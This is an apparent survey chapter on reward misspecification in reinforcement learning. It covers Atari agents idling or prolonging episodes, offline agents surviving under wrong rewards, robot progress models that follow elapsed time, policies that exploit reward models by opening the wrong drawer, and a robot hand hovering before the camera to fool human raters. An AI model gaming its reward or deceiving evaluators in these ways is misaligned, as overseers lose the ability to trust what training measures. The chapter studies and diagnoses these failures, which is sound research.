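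Adding a long idle game in last place is an easy repair, and it works because a reward for every step no longer fits the ranking, but someone had to think of idling first. *Imitating the Imperfect* (2026) points out that T-REX and similar methods train agents on a fixed reward, which can cause trouble when an agent reaches states that are not in the demonstrations. The idle game covers one set of such states, and an agent may find others.

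### What agents learned from these rewards

Brown and colleagues built the idle player by hand to test the learned reward, and no agent in their Bayesian REX experiments learned to behave like it. Agents trained on the learned rewards scored higher than the best recording in all five games, averaging more than 5,500 points in Beam Rider. So a reward that scores one behaviour far too highly can still train a good player.

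Discounting may help explain this, since agents usually train with it and the predicted returns are undiscounted. With γ at 0.99, an endless run of idle steps in Beam Rider would be worth about 0.1 and an endless run of steps like D's about 1.9, so idling beats playing there only if the agent looks very far ahead. In Seaquest, both would be worth about 2.5, so discounting would not make playing the better choice.

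Agents trained with a related method, D-REX, did learn to idle. *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations* (Brown, Goo and Niekum, 2019) described this method, which creates its own rankings. It trains a copy of the demonstrator, makes the copy act more and more randomly, and assumes that more randomness means worse play. The learned reward often gave agents a small positive reward for staying alive, so some stayed at the start screen to accumulate it. The researchers fixed this by adding four idle recordings of 500 steps for each game and ranking them last. D-REX uses the same sigmoid as T-REX, so these recordings could bring the reward for idling close to zero but not below it.

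The researchers also worried that the sigmoid alone might explain the agents' scores, so they trained agents on a reward of 1 for every step. In Beam Rider, these agents scored 5,584, more than twice the best demonstration's score, while D-REX agents scored 7,220. In Pong, they did slightly better than D-REX agents. But they scored 0 in Enduro and 1 in Seaquest, where D-REX agents scored 248 and 801. D-REX had therefore learned more than a survival bonus, although a high score in a game like Beam Rider is weak evidence of that.

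An agent can also keep playing but give up points for a longer game. Brown and Niekum trained a Beam Rider agent on the average of their sampled rewards. It lasted 8,228 steps, nearly three times as long as player D, but scored only about a third as much. Its predicted return was still higher, at 97.4 compared with D's 20.7. Its pessimistic return was higher too, so checking that measure did not reveal the problem. The longer game explains only part of the gap in predicted return, because the agent also earned about 1.7 times as much predicted reward per step.

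The clearest exploit came from an agent trained on an earlier version of the Bayesian REX reward, which used features learned from fewer training tasks. In Beam Rider, the agent repeatedly pressed left and right, which kept its ship between two of the enemies' firing lanes. It could survive for a very long time this way but scored only 2.2 points in its first 2,000 steps.

With the later version of the reward, Brown and colleagues scored those 2,000 steps at 28.8 and 2,000 steps by an agent trained on the true score at 36.7, so the reward ranked the two correctly. But cutting both games to the same length removed the exploit's main advantage. If the reward kept accumulating at the same rate, the agent moving left and right would pass player D's full-game return of 57.6 after about 4,000 steps.

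## Offline learning: long survival even when the reward is wrong

In the Atari tests, Brown and colleagues could trace the appeal of long games to the learned reward. But agents can also prolong their episodes when the reward gives them no credit for doing so, or even penalizes every step. *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Misra and colleagues, 2023) found many such agents among those that learn only from recordings.

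### Learning from a fixed dataset

Most of the agents described so far practised in their environment, so an agent that overrated an action could discover the mistake by trying it. In offline reinforcement learning, the agent gets only a fixed dataset, in which each entry records a state, the action someone took there, the reward and the next state. Offline learning is useful when practice would be slow or dangerous, but the agent has no evidence about actions that nobody took in the dataset. Its estimates for these may be far too high, and an agent that picks the action with the highest estimate will tend to pick overestimated ones.

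Most offline algorithms deal with this through pessimism, rating behaviour lower when the data contain few examples of it, as Zhu and colleagues proposed for learned rewards. Some subtract a penalty that grows as examples become rarer, and others keep the policy close to the recorded behaviour. ATAC, the algorithm in Li and colleagues' main example, trains a second network to produce low estimates of the policy's value that still roughly fit the data.

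### A hopping robot trained on the wrong reward

The example uses Hopper, the simulated one-legged robot, and recordings from D4RL, a popular collection of offline datasets. The true reward is 1 for each step the robot stays up, plus its forward speed, minus a small penalty for effort. Li and colleagues replaced it with zero, with random numbers between 0 and 1, or with its negative. Under the negated reward, each step of hopping forward earns less than −1, so falling over at once would seem to be the best plan.

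The table shows the results for recordings of a moderately good agent. A random policy scores about 0 and an expert about 100. Episodes last at most 1,000 steps.

| Policy | Score on the true task | Average episode length |
|---|---|---|
| The recorded agent | 44.3 | 457 |
| Behavioural cloning | 53.3 | 541 |
| ATAC, true reward | 84.8 | 808 |
| ATAC, zero reward | 94.0 | 1,000 |
| ATAC, random reward | 92.3 | 999 |
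| ATAC, negated reward | 91.5 | 998 |

All three wrong rewards led to longer episodes and higher scores than the true reward. The agents weren't simply copying the recordings, because a robot trained to do that, by behavioural cloning, fell after about 541 steps.

The agents did get some indirect help. Li and colleagues tuned the degree of pessimism separately for each reward, keeping whichever of four settings scored best on the true task. For the wrong rewards, they also removed the steps in which the robot fell, because otherwise the agent could have stayed within the data by falling. The deletion doesn't explain the high scores, since ATAC scored 88.1 with the true reward and the same steps removed. But these agents therefore never saw an episode end, so the algorithm determined what they assumed about the steps after a recording stopped.

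### How pessimism makes stopping expensive

Value after an episode ends is usually counted as zero, so an agent that loses 1 per step does best by ending the episode. Pessimism can reverse this. With γ at 0.99, losing 1 per step forever gives a discounted return of −100. Li and colleagues' settings for ATAC allow value estimates as low as twice the worst possible return, which would be −200 here. The table shows what happens if the algorithm assigns that value to everything outside the data.

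| Behaviour, at −1 per step | Return if ending is worth 0 | Return if leaving the data is worth −200 |
|---|---|---|
| Stop at once | 0 | −200 |
| Stop after 100 steps | −63 | −137 |
| Continue forever | −100 | −100 |

When the algorithm treats leaving the data as worse than any outcome the reward can produce, the agent stays within the data for as long as it can. Li and colleagues call this the survival instinct. It resembles the survival bias that a positive per-step reward offset produces, but it comes from the algorithm, and a negative reward doesn't remove it.

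They prove a general version. Suppose a policy receives a penalty of 1 whenever it takes an action that the data never show in that state, and 0 otherwise. A sufficiently pessimistic algorithm then approximately maximizes the return under whatever reward the data contain, subject to a total expected penalty of zero. The reward therefore affects only the choice between policies that stay within the data, and a reward of zero everywhere gives no basis for that choice.

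Behavioural cloning, by contrast, doesn't take later consequences into account. At each step it picks an action that is typical of the recordings, even if that action leads to a situation the recordings don't cover.

### When staying in the data means doing well

An agent can survive without hopping forward, so survival alone doesn't explain the high scores. Li and colleagues also point to what they call length bias, where the longer trajectories in a dataset are also closer to optimal. (In work on language models, the term instead refers to a reward model's preference for long answers.) In the Hopper recordings, score is almost proportional to length because the recorded agent hopped forward until it fell.

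A small grid world with a key and some lava shows how the two parts combine. The true reward is +1 for touching the key and −1 for touching lava. Recordings stop early if the agent touches lava, and an agent that reaches the key can stay there forever. The learning algorithm subtracts a penalty proportional to 1/√n for an action that appears n times, so an action seen once gets ten times the penalty of one seen 100 times. It also gives the lowest possible return to any recording that stops before the time limit. With each of the three wrong rewards, the agent learned the same policy and reached the key, while behavioural cloning failed.

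Formally, a dataset has length bias if any policy that almost never leaves the data is nearly optimal under the true reward. In a task limited to H steps, this holds if every recording that lasts all H steps has a true return close to the best possible, no matter how bad the shorter recordings are. It also holds if whoever collects the data stops recording whenever the reward falls far below its maximum.

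Length bias is one form of the paper's "positive data bias." The data have a positive bias of 1/ε if every policy that solves the constrained problem under any of the wrong rewards being considered has a true return within ε of the best. By the main theorem, a pessimistic enough algorithm, given enough data, will then learn a policy that rarely leaves the data and whose true return is within about ε of the best.

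The theorem has several other conditions:

- The rewards in the data must lie between −1 and 1.
- The data must cover what the best policy would do, and at least one policy must be able to stay within them indefinitely.
- Leaving the data slightly more often must not sharply increase the reward a policy can collect.

The proof also ignores how hard it may be to find a policy that survives, which is a real problem for neural networks.

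Length bias is probably common, since people collecting robot data often stop the robot before it damages something or abandon a failing attempt. But Li and colleagues warn that even the right reward may not produce the behaviour a user wants if the behaviour in the data conflicts with it.

### Where the effect fails

Li and colleagues trained about 16,000 agents with five algorithms. They tested wrong rewards on 15 D4RL datasets of simulated robots running or hopping, and on 15 datasets from Meta-World, a set of robot-arm tasks.

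The effect mostly disappeared on HalfCheetah, where every episode lasts 1,000 steps, so length doesn't indicate quality. On a mixture of moderate and expert recordings, ATAC scored 91.5 with the true reward and between 41 and 46 with wrong rewards, below the recordings' average of 64.4. With expert recordings alone, it scored above 92 with every reward, because the only way to stay within such data is to act like an expert.

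Another Hopper dataset contains recordings from many stages of an agent's training, so it includes many different ways of staying upright. On this dataset, PSPI, an algorithm similar to ATAC, scored 101.4 with the true reward and 31.0 with the negated one, and its episodes lasted all 1,000 steps with both. A score of 31 is about what the robot would get for standing still, much as the agent that Kostrikov and colleagues trained with an untrained discriminator did. With the negated reward, the agent apparently did what the theory predicts: it put survival first, then chose the way of surviving that moved it forward least.

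Something similar happened with recordings of random flailing, in which the robot fell after 22 steps on average. ATAC kept the robot upright for 79 steps with the true reward and 959 with the negated one. Li and colleagues find a strong length bias in these recordings. The negated reward also produced a higher score, 30.5 against 5.6 with the true reward. That is still low, presumably because the recordings, which averaged only 1.2, contained little good hopping for the agent to stay close to.

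Two other popular algorithms, IQL and CQL, often did badly with wrong rewards. On recordings of a moderately skilled two-legged robot (Walker2d), CQL scored 81.4 with the true reward and between 1 and 15 with the wrong ones. But it scored only 2.1 with the true reward when the researchers removed the falls from the data, so the wrong rewards may not have caused the low scores. Li and colleagues suspect that CQL's training becomes unstable when no recording ends in a fall.

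### Finishing can count as surviving

In the Meta-World tasks, the robot arm should finish quickly, so a survival instinct might do harm. Li and colleagues rescaled the true reward to run from −1 to 0, so the negated reward gives up to 1 per step, and more when the arm is doing worse. In ordinary online training, this reward could easily teach an arm never to finish.

Many of the offline agents completed their tasks anyway. In a task where the arm inserts a peg, behavioural cloning succeeded 58% of the time, while ATAC succeeded 82% of the time with the true reward and 92% with the negated one. In a pushing task, behavioural cloning succeeded 19% of the time, and ATAC succeeded 48% of the time with the true reward and 27% with the negated one. Results varied a lot, and in a drawer-opening task ATAC did worse than behavioural cloning with every reward, including the true one.

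The explanation is again what the algorithm assumes happens after the last step. The researchers changed the tasks so that success ended the episode and counted as an absorbing state, while failed attempts ran out of time after 500 steps. The algorithm therefore treats a successful recording as continuing forever, but has no data on what follows a failed one. With a discount factor of 0.998, a failed attempt could collect at most about 316 over its 500 steps. If everything afterwards had the lowest value the settings allowed, −1,000, that would subtract about 368 after discounting. The total would then be negative, so finishing the task with zero reward would be better.

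In the original Meta-World tasks, success doesn't end the episode, so all recordings would be 500 steps long. Li and colleagues note that such data would generally have no positive bias.

### Benchmarks that need no reward

As in imitation learning, a task that a constant reward can solve is a poor test of a learned reward. Shin, Dragan and Brown (2023) encountered this problem in *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning* while preparing to test rewards learned from comparisons of recorded clips. To check which D4RL tasks needed a reward at all, they replaced every reward in a dataset with zero or with the dataset's average reward.

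On 12 of 17 tasks, the better of these trivial rewards fell short of the true reward's result by less than 20% of the gap between that result and the worst baseline's. The baselines also included a random policy. The other five tasks were two mazes, a traffic simulation, a kitchen task and HalfCheetah with random recordings. Shin and colleagues concluded that a reward matters most when the recordings are random or come from many different tasks.

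The next table combines their results for two of the tasks. A score of 100 matches training on the true reward, and 0 matches a random policy.

| Task | Zero reward | Average reward | Best learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, moderately good recordings | 83.4 | 103.6 | 93.6 |
| Small maze | 10.0 | 12.8 | 93.5 |

The learned reward clearly taught the agent something in the maze, but on Hopper it did worse than giving the same reward at every step. The last column alone makes the learned rewards look equally good.

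Shin and colleagues attribute the results on expert data to the similarity between offline learning and behavioural cloning. They show that their algorithm, AWR, becomes behavioural cloning when all rewards are zero. This similarity cannot fully explain the results for the average reward, which beat zero reward on all five Hopper datasets. The average reward in Hopper is positive, so it acts as a constant bonus for each step and favours staying up. On HalfCheetah, where episodes have a fixed length, neither the average reward nor zero reward was consistently better. This fits the bonus explanation, though each result averages only three training runs.

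*Listwise Reward Estimation for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that most earlier papers in its field tested their methods on D4RL, and argues for a new dataset on which survival alone is not enough. *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026) mainly uses a different set of tasks for the same reason. But *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (Zhou and Biyik, 2026) still tests its learned rewards partly on D4RL, and reports that the resulting policies are competitive with those trained on rewards from other methods. On tasks that a constant reward can solve, such a result would be weak evidence that the learned rewards are accurate.

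### A constant-reward control

Long episodes are weak evidence that a learned reward favors length. Li and colleagues' agents lasted almost as long as possible both when the reward was always zero and when it penalized every step. Anyone who had trained the same agents on a learned reward could easily have attributed the long episodes to the reward, when the data and the algorithm had caused them.

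A simple check is to retrain on the same data with the same algorithm, replacing the learned reward with a constant. A constant of zero shows how long the agent survives without any incentive from the reward, and a positive constant shows how much a pure survival bonus adds. If the learned reward produces much longer episodes than zero does, it probably rewards duration or something correlated with it. If the episodes are equally long, the reward may still favour length, but the agent's behaviour can't reveal it. In that case, it makes more sense to score long and short recordings directly, as Brown and colleagues did with their idle player.

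Li and colleagues recommend training on zero, random and negated rewards when testing an offline algorithm. They estimate the data's positive bias by dividing the best possible score by the gap between that score and the worst of the three results. With 100 as the best score, ATAC's results give about 12 for the moderately good Hopper recordings and 1.7 for the mixed HalfCheetah ones. The estimate depends on the algorithm, so a low figure from a weakly pessimistic algorithm doesn't rule out a bias that a more pessimistic one would exploit.

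## Robot reward models that can mistake elapsed time for task progress

Most of the reward models described so far scored a single task. A household robot would need a new one for every chore, so robotics researchers are building general models that can score a video of any task, given a written instruction. Many of these models estimate how much of the task the robot has completed. They often learn this from recordings in which the progress label is the fraction of time elapsed.

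### Progress labels from the clock

A progress model usually starts as a vision-language model, a neural network that takes images and text and produces text. Researchers train it further to score progress from 0 to 1, given an instruction such as "put the cup on the shelf" and frames from the robot's camera. One frame is often not enough, because progress is a "latent and history-dependent task state" (*Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning*, 2026).

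Scoring every frame by hand would be slow, so researchers label frames by elapsed time. In general, frame t of a demonstration with T frames gets the label t/T. In *Large Reward Models*, Wu, Yuan and colleagues (2026) sampled 11 evenly spaced frames from each recording and labelled them 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1. The recordings came from 24 datasets and mostly showed the task going well. They trained a model on these labels and used its scores as the reward for improving a robot's policy.

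Suppose a demonstration has 50 frames. The robot grips the cup at frame 25, which is labeled 0.5, and sets it on the shelf at frame 50, which is labeled 1. A network can match these labels by learning what a gripped cup and a shelved cup look like, or by working out how far into the recording each frame comes. If every training example is a smooth success, both methods fit the labels equally well.

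Elapsed time and task progress diverge when an attempt fails. Suppose a robot grips a cup at frame 25, drops it at frame 30 and stands still until the video ends at frame 50. After the drop, its true progress is back to about zero. But a model that scores each frame only by its position in the video would give 0.6 at the drop and the maximum score of 1 at the end.

The harm depends on how the score is turned into a reward. Some methods use the score itself as the reward at every step. If finishing the task ends the episode and the score is just the fraction of a 50-step limit that has elapsed, the robot receives a total of 6.5 for finishing at step 25 and 25.5 for finishing at step 50, so it does better by finishing later. A bonus for success doesn't change this, because the robot can still get it by finishing on the last step. Even an accurate score has this weakness, another form of survival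 bias, because a robot that hovers at 90% completion receives 0.9 per step.

Other methods use potential-based shaping, which rewards the robot only for changes in the score, so a longer episode does not by itself add reward. But if the score rises with elapsed time, the robot is still rewarded for a step on which it drops a cup.

### Shuffled and rewound videos

Ma, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *Vision Language Models are In-Context Value Learners*, found the same problem in a model with no robot training. They gave Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google model, the frames of a video in order and asked what percentage of the task was complete at each frame. It tended to return steadily rising percentages for every video, regardless of how good the attempt was. They suspect that this tendency came from other training on ordered video.

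GVL shuffles a video's frames before asking the model to estimate task progress, so the model has to judge each frame by what it shows. The first frame stays in place because many videos look just as plausible in reverse, and the model would otherwise have no way to tell which end came first.

Value-order correlation (VOC), introduced to test GVL, measures how consistently a model's scores for a video rise over time. It runs from −1 to 1, and a good model should score close to 1 on expert demonstrations. GVL's VOC was mostly high across 1,000 videos from 50 datasets. This result is informative because GVL receives the frames shuffled and has to recover their order from the images. A model that receives frames in order could get a perfect VOC by counting them, but later researchers have used VOC for such models too.

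*ReWiND* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2025) trained a small progress model on t/T labels and tried to block the shortcut in two ways. Networks of this type normally receive a position code for every frame, but Zhang and colleagues noticed that the model could "cheat" by reading progress from these codes. One of their two fixes was to attach a code only to the first frame.

They also made artificial failures by playing demonstrations forward and then partly backwards. In reverse, a robot gripping a cup looks a little like one dropping it. If a 100-frame video runs to frame 60 and then rewinds by 20 frames, the progress labels climb to 0.6 and fall back to 0.4. The edited video has 80 frames, so a model that counted frames would predict 0.8 at the end. To make the model use the instruction as well, they paired videos with instructions for other tasks and labeled every frame zero.

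ReWiND uses the progress score as the reward at every step and adds a bonus for success. In simulated tasks the robot hadn't seen before, it did about twice as well as the alternatives, and it improved a real two-armed robot's existing policy fivefold. These gains come from the whole method, which also includes pre-training the policy on demonstrations, so they don't show how much the rewinding contributed.

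A reward model trained on rewound videos might also learn to lower its score for motion that looks reversed, yet still miss a cup rolling off the table. As Liang, Lin and colleagues (2026) point out in *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era*, a real dropped object falls forwards in time.

### Learning from failed attempts

Training on real failures is the obvious alternative, but t/T, the fraction of time elapsed, can't label progress in a failed attempt. One response is to grade the whole attempt, as RoboReward, released by Tony Lee, Andrew Wagenmaker and colleagues in 2026, does on a scale from 1 to 5. Its training data include some natural failures, successful attempts cut short so that they earn partial credit, and successful attempts paired with the wrong instruction.

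*Robometer* (Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) keeps the t/T labels for expert demonstrations but also trains its model to predict which of two videos better carries out an instruction. The pairs contrast a success with a failure, the right task with a different one, or a normal video with a rewound one. Failed attempts therefore don't need individual scores. The researchers sampled eight frames from each video, regardless of length, so that the model could not treat length as a sign of quality.

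They trained it on more than a million recordings and tested it on videos from new scenes. Three of the six types of robot or hand in these videos were also missing from the training data. The table shows what each kind of training added. Ranking agreement compares the model's final scores with the true order of failed, mediocre and successful attempts at the same task. It is 1 if every pair is in the right order and −1 if every pair is reversed. The last column shows the average gap between the final scores of successful and failed attempts.

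| Training | VOC on successful attempts | Ranking agreement | Gap between success and failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress labels only | 0.93 | 0.31 | 0.08 |
| With comparisons, but no failed attempts | 0.95 | 0.54 | 0.24 |
| With comparisons and failed attempts | 0.94 | 0.64 | 0.32 |

On successful videos, the scores from the model trained only on progress labels tracked elapsed time almost perfectly, yet the model scored failures only 0.08 lower than successes. The three models look about equally good on VOC alone. The comparisons helped even when the data contained no failed attempts, probably because the mismatched and rewound videos already gave examples of high elapsed time with little progress.

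In a smaller simulated version of this test, robots trained with the better-ranking reward models also learned faster.

### Predicting the seconds left

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RynnValue*, still used time as the label, but their model predicts how many seconds remain until the task is complete. They could read this from the timestamps of over 7,000 hours of video, without collecting any comparisons. Unlike a percentage, a number of seconds also means the same thing in a short task and a long one.

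Because the labels are still based on time, Huang and colleagues blocked three ways a model could guess them without looking at the scene. During training, they sampled frames at irregular intervals so that the labels would not decrease in even steps. They also gave half of the training sequences no chronological order and made the rest move mostly forwards, with occasional jumps back.

The third measure stops the model from basing one prediction on another. The model estimates the time left at each of eight frames, and ordinarily each estimate could draw on the ones before it. If the earlier estimates were 12, 10 and 8 seconds, the next would likely be 6, whatever the frame shows. Huang and colleagues restricted the network's attention, the mechanism that passes information between parts of the input, so that each estimate could use the frames and the instruction but not the other estimates.

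They then retrained the model with one component missing at a time and measured ranking agreement on the same test videos as Robometer.

| Version of RynnValue | Ranking agreement |
|---|---|
| Full model | 0.704 |
| Without restricted attention | 0.611 |
| With frames at regular intervals | 0.207 |
| Without order shuffling | 0.159 |

This is the most direct evidence that elapsed time works as a shortcut. All four versions had the same kind of labels, but when the order or spacing of the frames revealed the answer, the model lost most of its ability to distinguish good attempts from bad ones. Restricting attention had a much smaller effect.

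Real robots trained online with the full model as the reward succeeded 72.5% of the time, compared with 52.5% for the best alternative. Huang and colleagues used potential-based shaping here, so the robots gained nothing by taking longer.

Time left is still an imperfect measure of progress. A slow demonstrator and a fast one can reach the same state with different amounts of time left, and a pause in the recording counts as distance from the goal.

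### Comparing moments within an attempt

The final outcome of an attempt doesn't show when it went wrong. A robot may do 90% of a task correctly and then drop the cup, or drop it, pick it up and succeed. In *Event2Reward* (Nie, Fan and colleagues, 2026), people and a language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, marked stalls, losses of progress and recoveries in recordings of real robots, drawn from a collection of about 100,000. On one set of 8,146 recordings, the people and the language model independently chose the same main category 88% of the time.

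The annotations compare progress between moments, so nobody had to estimate how complete the task was at each one. For a drop and recovery, the annotation records only that progress was lower while the cup was on the floor than before or after. Training penalizes the model unless its score for the cup on the floor is lower than its scores before and after by a set margin. For a stall, the score has to stay close to its value when the stall began. Smooth successes keep their time labels, which set the overall scale from 0 to 1.

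Nie and colleagues adapted the model to each new task with a small number of recordings and rewarded robots for changes in its score. After 30 minutes of training on real robots, the average success rate on three part-insertion tasks was 60.0%, compared with 37.8% with Robometer and about 23% when the only reward was for success. On three easier tasks, it was 90.0%, compared with 81.7% with Robometer.

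In the controlled comparisons, where every version started from the same time-trained model, marking events within an attempt improved later policy learning more than comparing whole attempts did. Combining time labels with event comparisons worked better than using either alone. Time labels therefore seem useful for setting the scale, as long as the model is also trained on other data that reveals where those labels fail.

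### How closely current models follow the clock

Liang, Lin and colleagues ran a broad independent test of these models in November 2026. They collected 1,117 videos of real robots attempting 52 tasks under the control of learned policies, so the failures occurred naturally. Annotators marked when the robot achieved each part of a task and when that part was lost. These labels track the robot's actual progress over time, which falls at least once in more than half of the attempts.

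The researchers tested 27 scoring systems, including general-purpose models with no special robot training. As a control, they added a fake one that ignored the video and returned the elapsed time. It got a VOC of exactly 1, higher than any real model's score, but never detected a loss of progress.

The next table shows VOC alongside the models' response to setbacks. The third column gives the percentage of real drops in progress where the model's score also dropped. The last column gives the percentage of drops in the model's score that matched a real drop in progress. About one in ten changes in progress was a drop, so a model guessing at random would get about 10% in the last column.

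| Model | VOC | True falls detected | Predicted falls that were real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time only | 1.00 | 0% | none predicted |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, given the whole video | 0.90 | 24% | 74% |
| Robometer-4B | 0.83 | 26% | 18% |
| RoboReward-4B | 0.81 | 4% | 21% |
| GVL with Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.79 | 42% | 17% |
| RynnValue-4B | 0.46 | 51% | 15% |

Of these models, RynnValue has the score that tracks elapsed time least, and it detects the most drops in progress, which was the aim of its training. But it also predicts many drops that didn't happen. RoboReward's score hardly changes, because its five-grade scale is too coarse to register most changes in progress. GPT-6.1 Sol is usually right when it lowers its score, but it misses three in four drops.

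Nearly two thirds of the systems gave scores that tracked elapsed time more closely than the task's true state in most attempts where the robot lost progress or never finished. In one video, a robot putting books away knocks over the whole shelf. Of the nine models whose scores the researchers plotted, five lowered their scores after the accident, and two ended with higher scores than before it.

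A model could produce scores that rise with time by rewarding task-like motion rather than counting frames, since robots usually keep moving, grasping and carrying things as time passes. Setting an object down in the wrong place also looks like progress, and general-purpose models were barely more likely to lower their score at such a moment than at any other. Liang, Lin and colleagues say that the scores follow the progression of the attempt, which covers both explanations. RynnValue's retraining experiments and GVL's shuffling suggest that frame order itself is a cue, but each concerns only one system.

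The weakness matters more for some uses than for others. RoboReward responded to the fewest falls, but its final grades were among the best for identifying complete attempts. The tenth of attempts it graded highest contained about twice as many full successes as a random selection. That is good enough for filtering recordings, but training a policy on the score at every step is much more demanding.

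### What policies exploit in simulation

The tests above show that some reward models follow elapsed time when they score recorded videos, but not whether a robot trained on one learns to exploit that. In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained policies against frozen reward models and measured the results from the simulator's records. The exploit they found involved the wrong object rather than elapsed time.

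In the main task, a robot arm had to open the middle drawer of a cabinet whose upper drawer was already slightly open. The starting policy opened the middle drawer in 17.2% of attempts and failed while pulling the upper drawer further open in 14.1%. Training changed these rates as follows, in percentage points.

| Reward used in training | Change in success | Change in wrong-drawer failures |
|---|---|---|
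| True task completion | +13.9 | +1.6 |
| Robometer, success estimate at the end | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| Robometer, its published training recipe | +5.7 | +11.1 |
| RoboReward-8B | +5.9 | +11.6 |

The success rate rose under every reward, so anyone watching only that number would have thought training was going well. In a more restricted set-up, where the policy could only choose among fixed sources of random variation, Luo and colleagues also found the problem with LIV, an older model that measures how well an image matches a sentence.

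The reward models had scored opening the wrong drawer no higher than opening the right one. On the starting policy's attempts, Robometer gave successes an average of 0.64, wrong-drawer failures 0.61, and all attempts together 0.32. Most failures made no progress and scored very low, so opening the wrong drawer earned a much higher reward than most other failures.

This is enough because of a standard result. When training maximizes reward but penalizes departure from the starting policy, the best policy multiplies the original probability of each attempt by exp(reward/β), where β is the strength of the penalty, and rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. Suppose β is 0.5 and every attempt receives its group's average reward. Successes then rise from 17% to 30% of attempts and wrong-drawer failures from 14% to 23%, while the share of failures that achieved nothing shrinks to match.

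With a strong penalty, an outcome becomes more common whenever it scores above the average of the attempts it competes with. Luo and colleagues used this rule before training to predict which outcomes would become more common. It was correct in all nine of their main studies, seven of which were predicted in advance. In a task that required a robot to stack a red cube, they used the rule to identify one of three arrangements as dangerous. Training on Robometer in that arrangement raised the share of attempts that stacked the wrong cube from 20% to 69%. In the other two arrangements, training eliminated such attempts.

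They also found a fix that works in a simulator. After each attempt, they put every object that the instruction didn't name back in its original place, rendered the frames again and scored the new frames with Robometer. On the starting policy's attempts, wrong-drawer failures then averaged 0.19, compared with 0.27 for all attempts. Training with these scores raised success by 14.1 points and wrong-drawer failures by only 1.9, close to the result with the true reward.

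False reports of success can make training fail. *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (Gumbsch, Barcellona et al., 2026) used a vision-language model to judge whether a simulated robot had fitted a nut onto a peg. The model often reported success as soon as the robot had picked up the nut. The policy learned to collect the resulting rewards and never completed the task. This failure, too, came from misjudging success, not from elapsed time.

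Neither experiment gave a policy much opportunity to earn reward by letting time pass. In the main CriticHack runs, Robometer gave one score at the end, so a longer attempt earned nothing extra. Its published recipe rewards progress at every step, but it also subtracts a penalty per step and ends the episode when the estimated chance of success passes 60%. In one set of drawer attempts, the estimate passed that threshold in 89% of wrong-drawer failures and only 73% of successes.

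The same rule suggests that elapsed time becomes exploitable when the robot can affect how long an attempt lasts and the reward adds up over steps. Stalled attempts can then outscore quick ones, and training should make them more common. If all attempts last equally long, a score that depends only on elapsed time is the same for all of them and favours none. To check for this risk before training, a researcher could have the reward model score the starting policy's stalled attempts and compare their totals with the average.

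### What happens on real robots

Luo and colleagues also ran their simulation-trained policies on a real robot arm, with 120 attempts for each kind of training. The starting policy opened the wrong drawer and failed in 8.3% of attempts. This rate was 24.2% after training on Robometer, 10.0% after training on true completion, and 10.8% after training on the repaired reward. The gap between the Robometer and true-completion policies is 14.2 points, with a 95% interval from about 4 to 25, so the direction of the effect is fairly clear but its size is uncertain. The behaviour learned in simulation carried over to the physical robot.

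In the *Robometer* experiments, robots learned directly in the real world. On a simple task, training with Robometer raised a policy's success rate from 20% to 85%, while training with RoboReward raised it to 55%. On a two-stage task, the policy trained with Robometer reached 70%, while training with RoboReward brought no improvement. Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues attribute this to RoboReward often giving its highest grade to the wrong behaviour, such as picking up the wrong object, which ended the attempt early and reinforced the mistake. Each success rate comes from only 20 test attempts.

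Robometer's training included videos paired with the wrong instruction, but the model still failed to distinguish two drawers in the same cabinet. Luo and colleagues recommend adding examples in which the robot performs the right action on a neighbouring object.

There is good evidence that policies exploit these reward models in simulation and on real robots, but in these experiments they exploit the models' confusion about objects and about success. The evidence on elapsed time comes from having the models score videos. RynnValue and Event2Reward's good results on real robots do not settle whether a policy could learn to stall, partly because both rewarded changes in the score, which removes most of the incentive to stall. A rising success rate would not rule out stalling, since wrong-drawer failures rose alongside success. To test for stalling, researchers would have to record how long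 the robot takes and how often it stops making progress, and compare these figures with those of a policy trained on true completion.

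## Reward models that respond to distractors and appearances in control tasks

Reward models can also pick up superficial features other than elapsed time, as with the robots that opened the wrong drawer. *Learning from human preferences* (2017), OpenAI's post announcing the comparison method of Christiano and colleagues, describes an early case. A simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp an object, while people judged its attempts on video. It learned to hover between the camera and the object so that it appeared to be grasping it. The researchers fixed the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene to help the evaluators judge depth.

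Here the people were fooled, so even a reward model that predicted their choices perfectly would have rewarded the illusion. But a reward model can also learn the wrong thing from correct labels, by relying on a feature that accompanies the reason for a choice instead of on the reason itself. Researchers call this error causal confusion, and they call the irrelevant feature a distractor.

### A distractor that predicts every choice

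*Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a robot arm that should pick up a box big enough for toys. Every comparison is between a large red box and a small blue one, and the person always prefers the large one, so colour predicts the person's choices just as well as size does.

For example, suppose the reward is a weighted sum of two inputs, size and colour. Size is 1 for a large box and 0 for a small one. Colour is 2 for red and 0 for blue, because colour fills more of the image and gives a stronger signal. If both weights start at zero, ordinary training raises each in proportion to how much its input differs between the two boxes, so the weight on colour is always twice the weight on size. When the model predicts each choice with 98% probability, the weights are 0.8 for size and 1.6 for colour.

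| Box picked up | Reward from size | Reward from colour | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large red (training) | 0.8 | 3.2 | 4.0 |
| Small blue (training) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Large blue (new) | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Small red (new) | 0 | 3.2 | 3.2 |

The model predicts every training comparison correctly. But when the choice is between a large blue box and a small red one, it gives only an 8% chance that the person would prefer the large box, so a robot trained on this reward picks up the small one. Thousands more comparisons of the original kind would leave the ratio of the weights unchanged, but comparing large blue boxes with small red ones would correct it.

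Hwang and colleagues tested reward models using simulated cubes and computer-generated preferences. During training, the larger cube in each task always had the same colour, and the researchers then swapped the colours. The accuracy of image-based reward models fell from 83% to 17% on a picking task and from 100% to 5% on a pulling task, so these models were mostly following colour. Models given a list of measurements instead of images did better. Their accuracy fell from 98% to 54% on picking but hardly changed on pushing.

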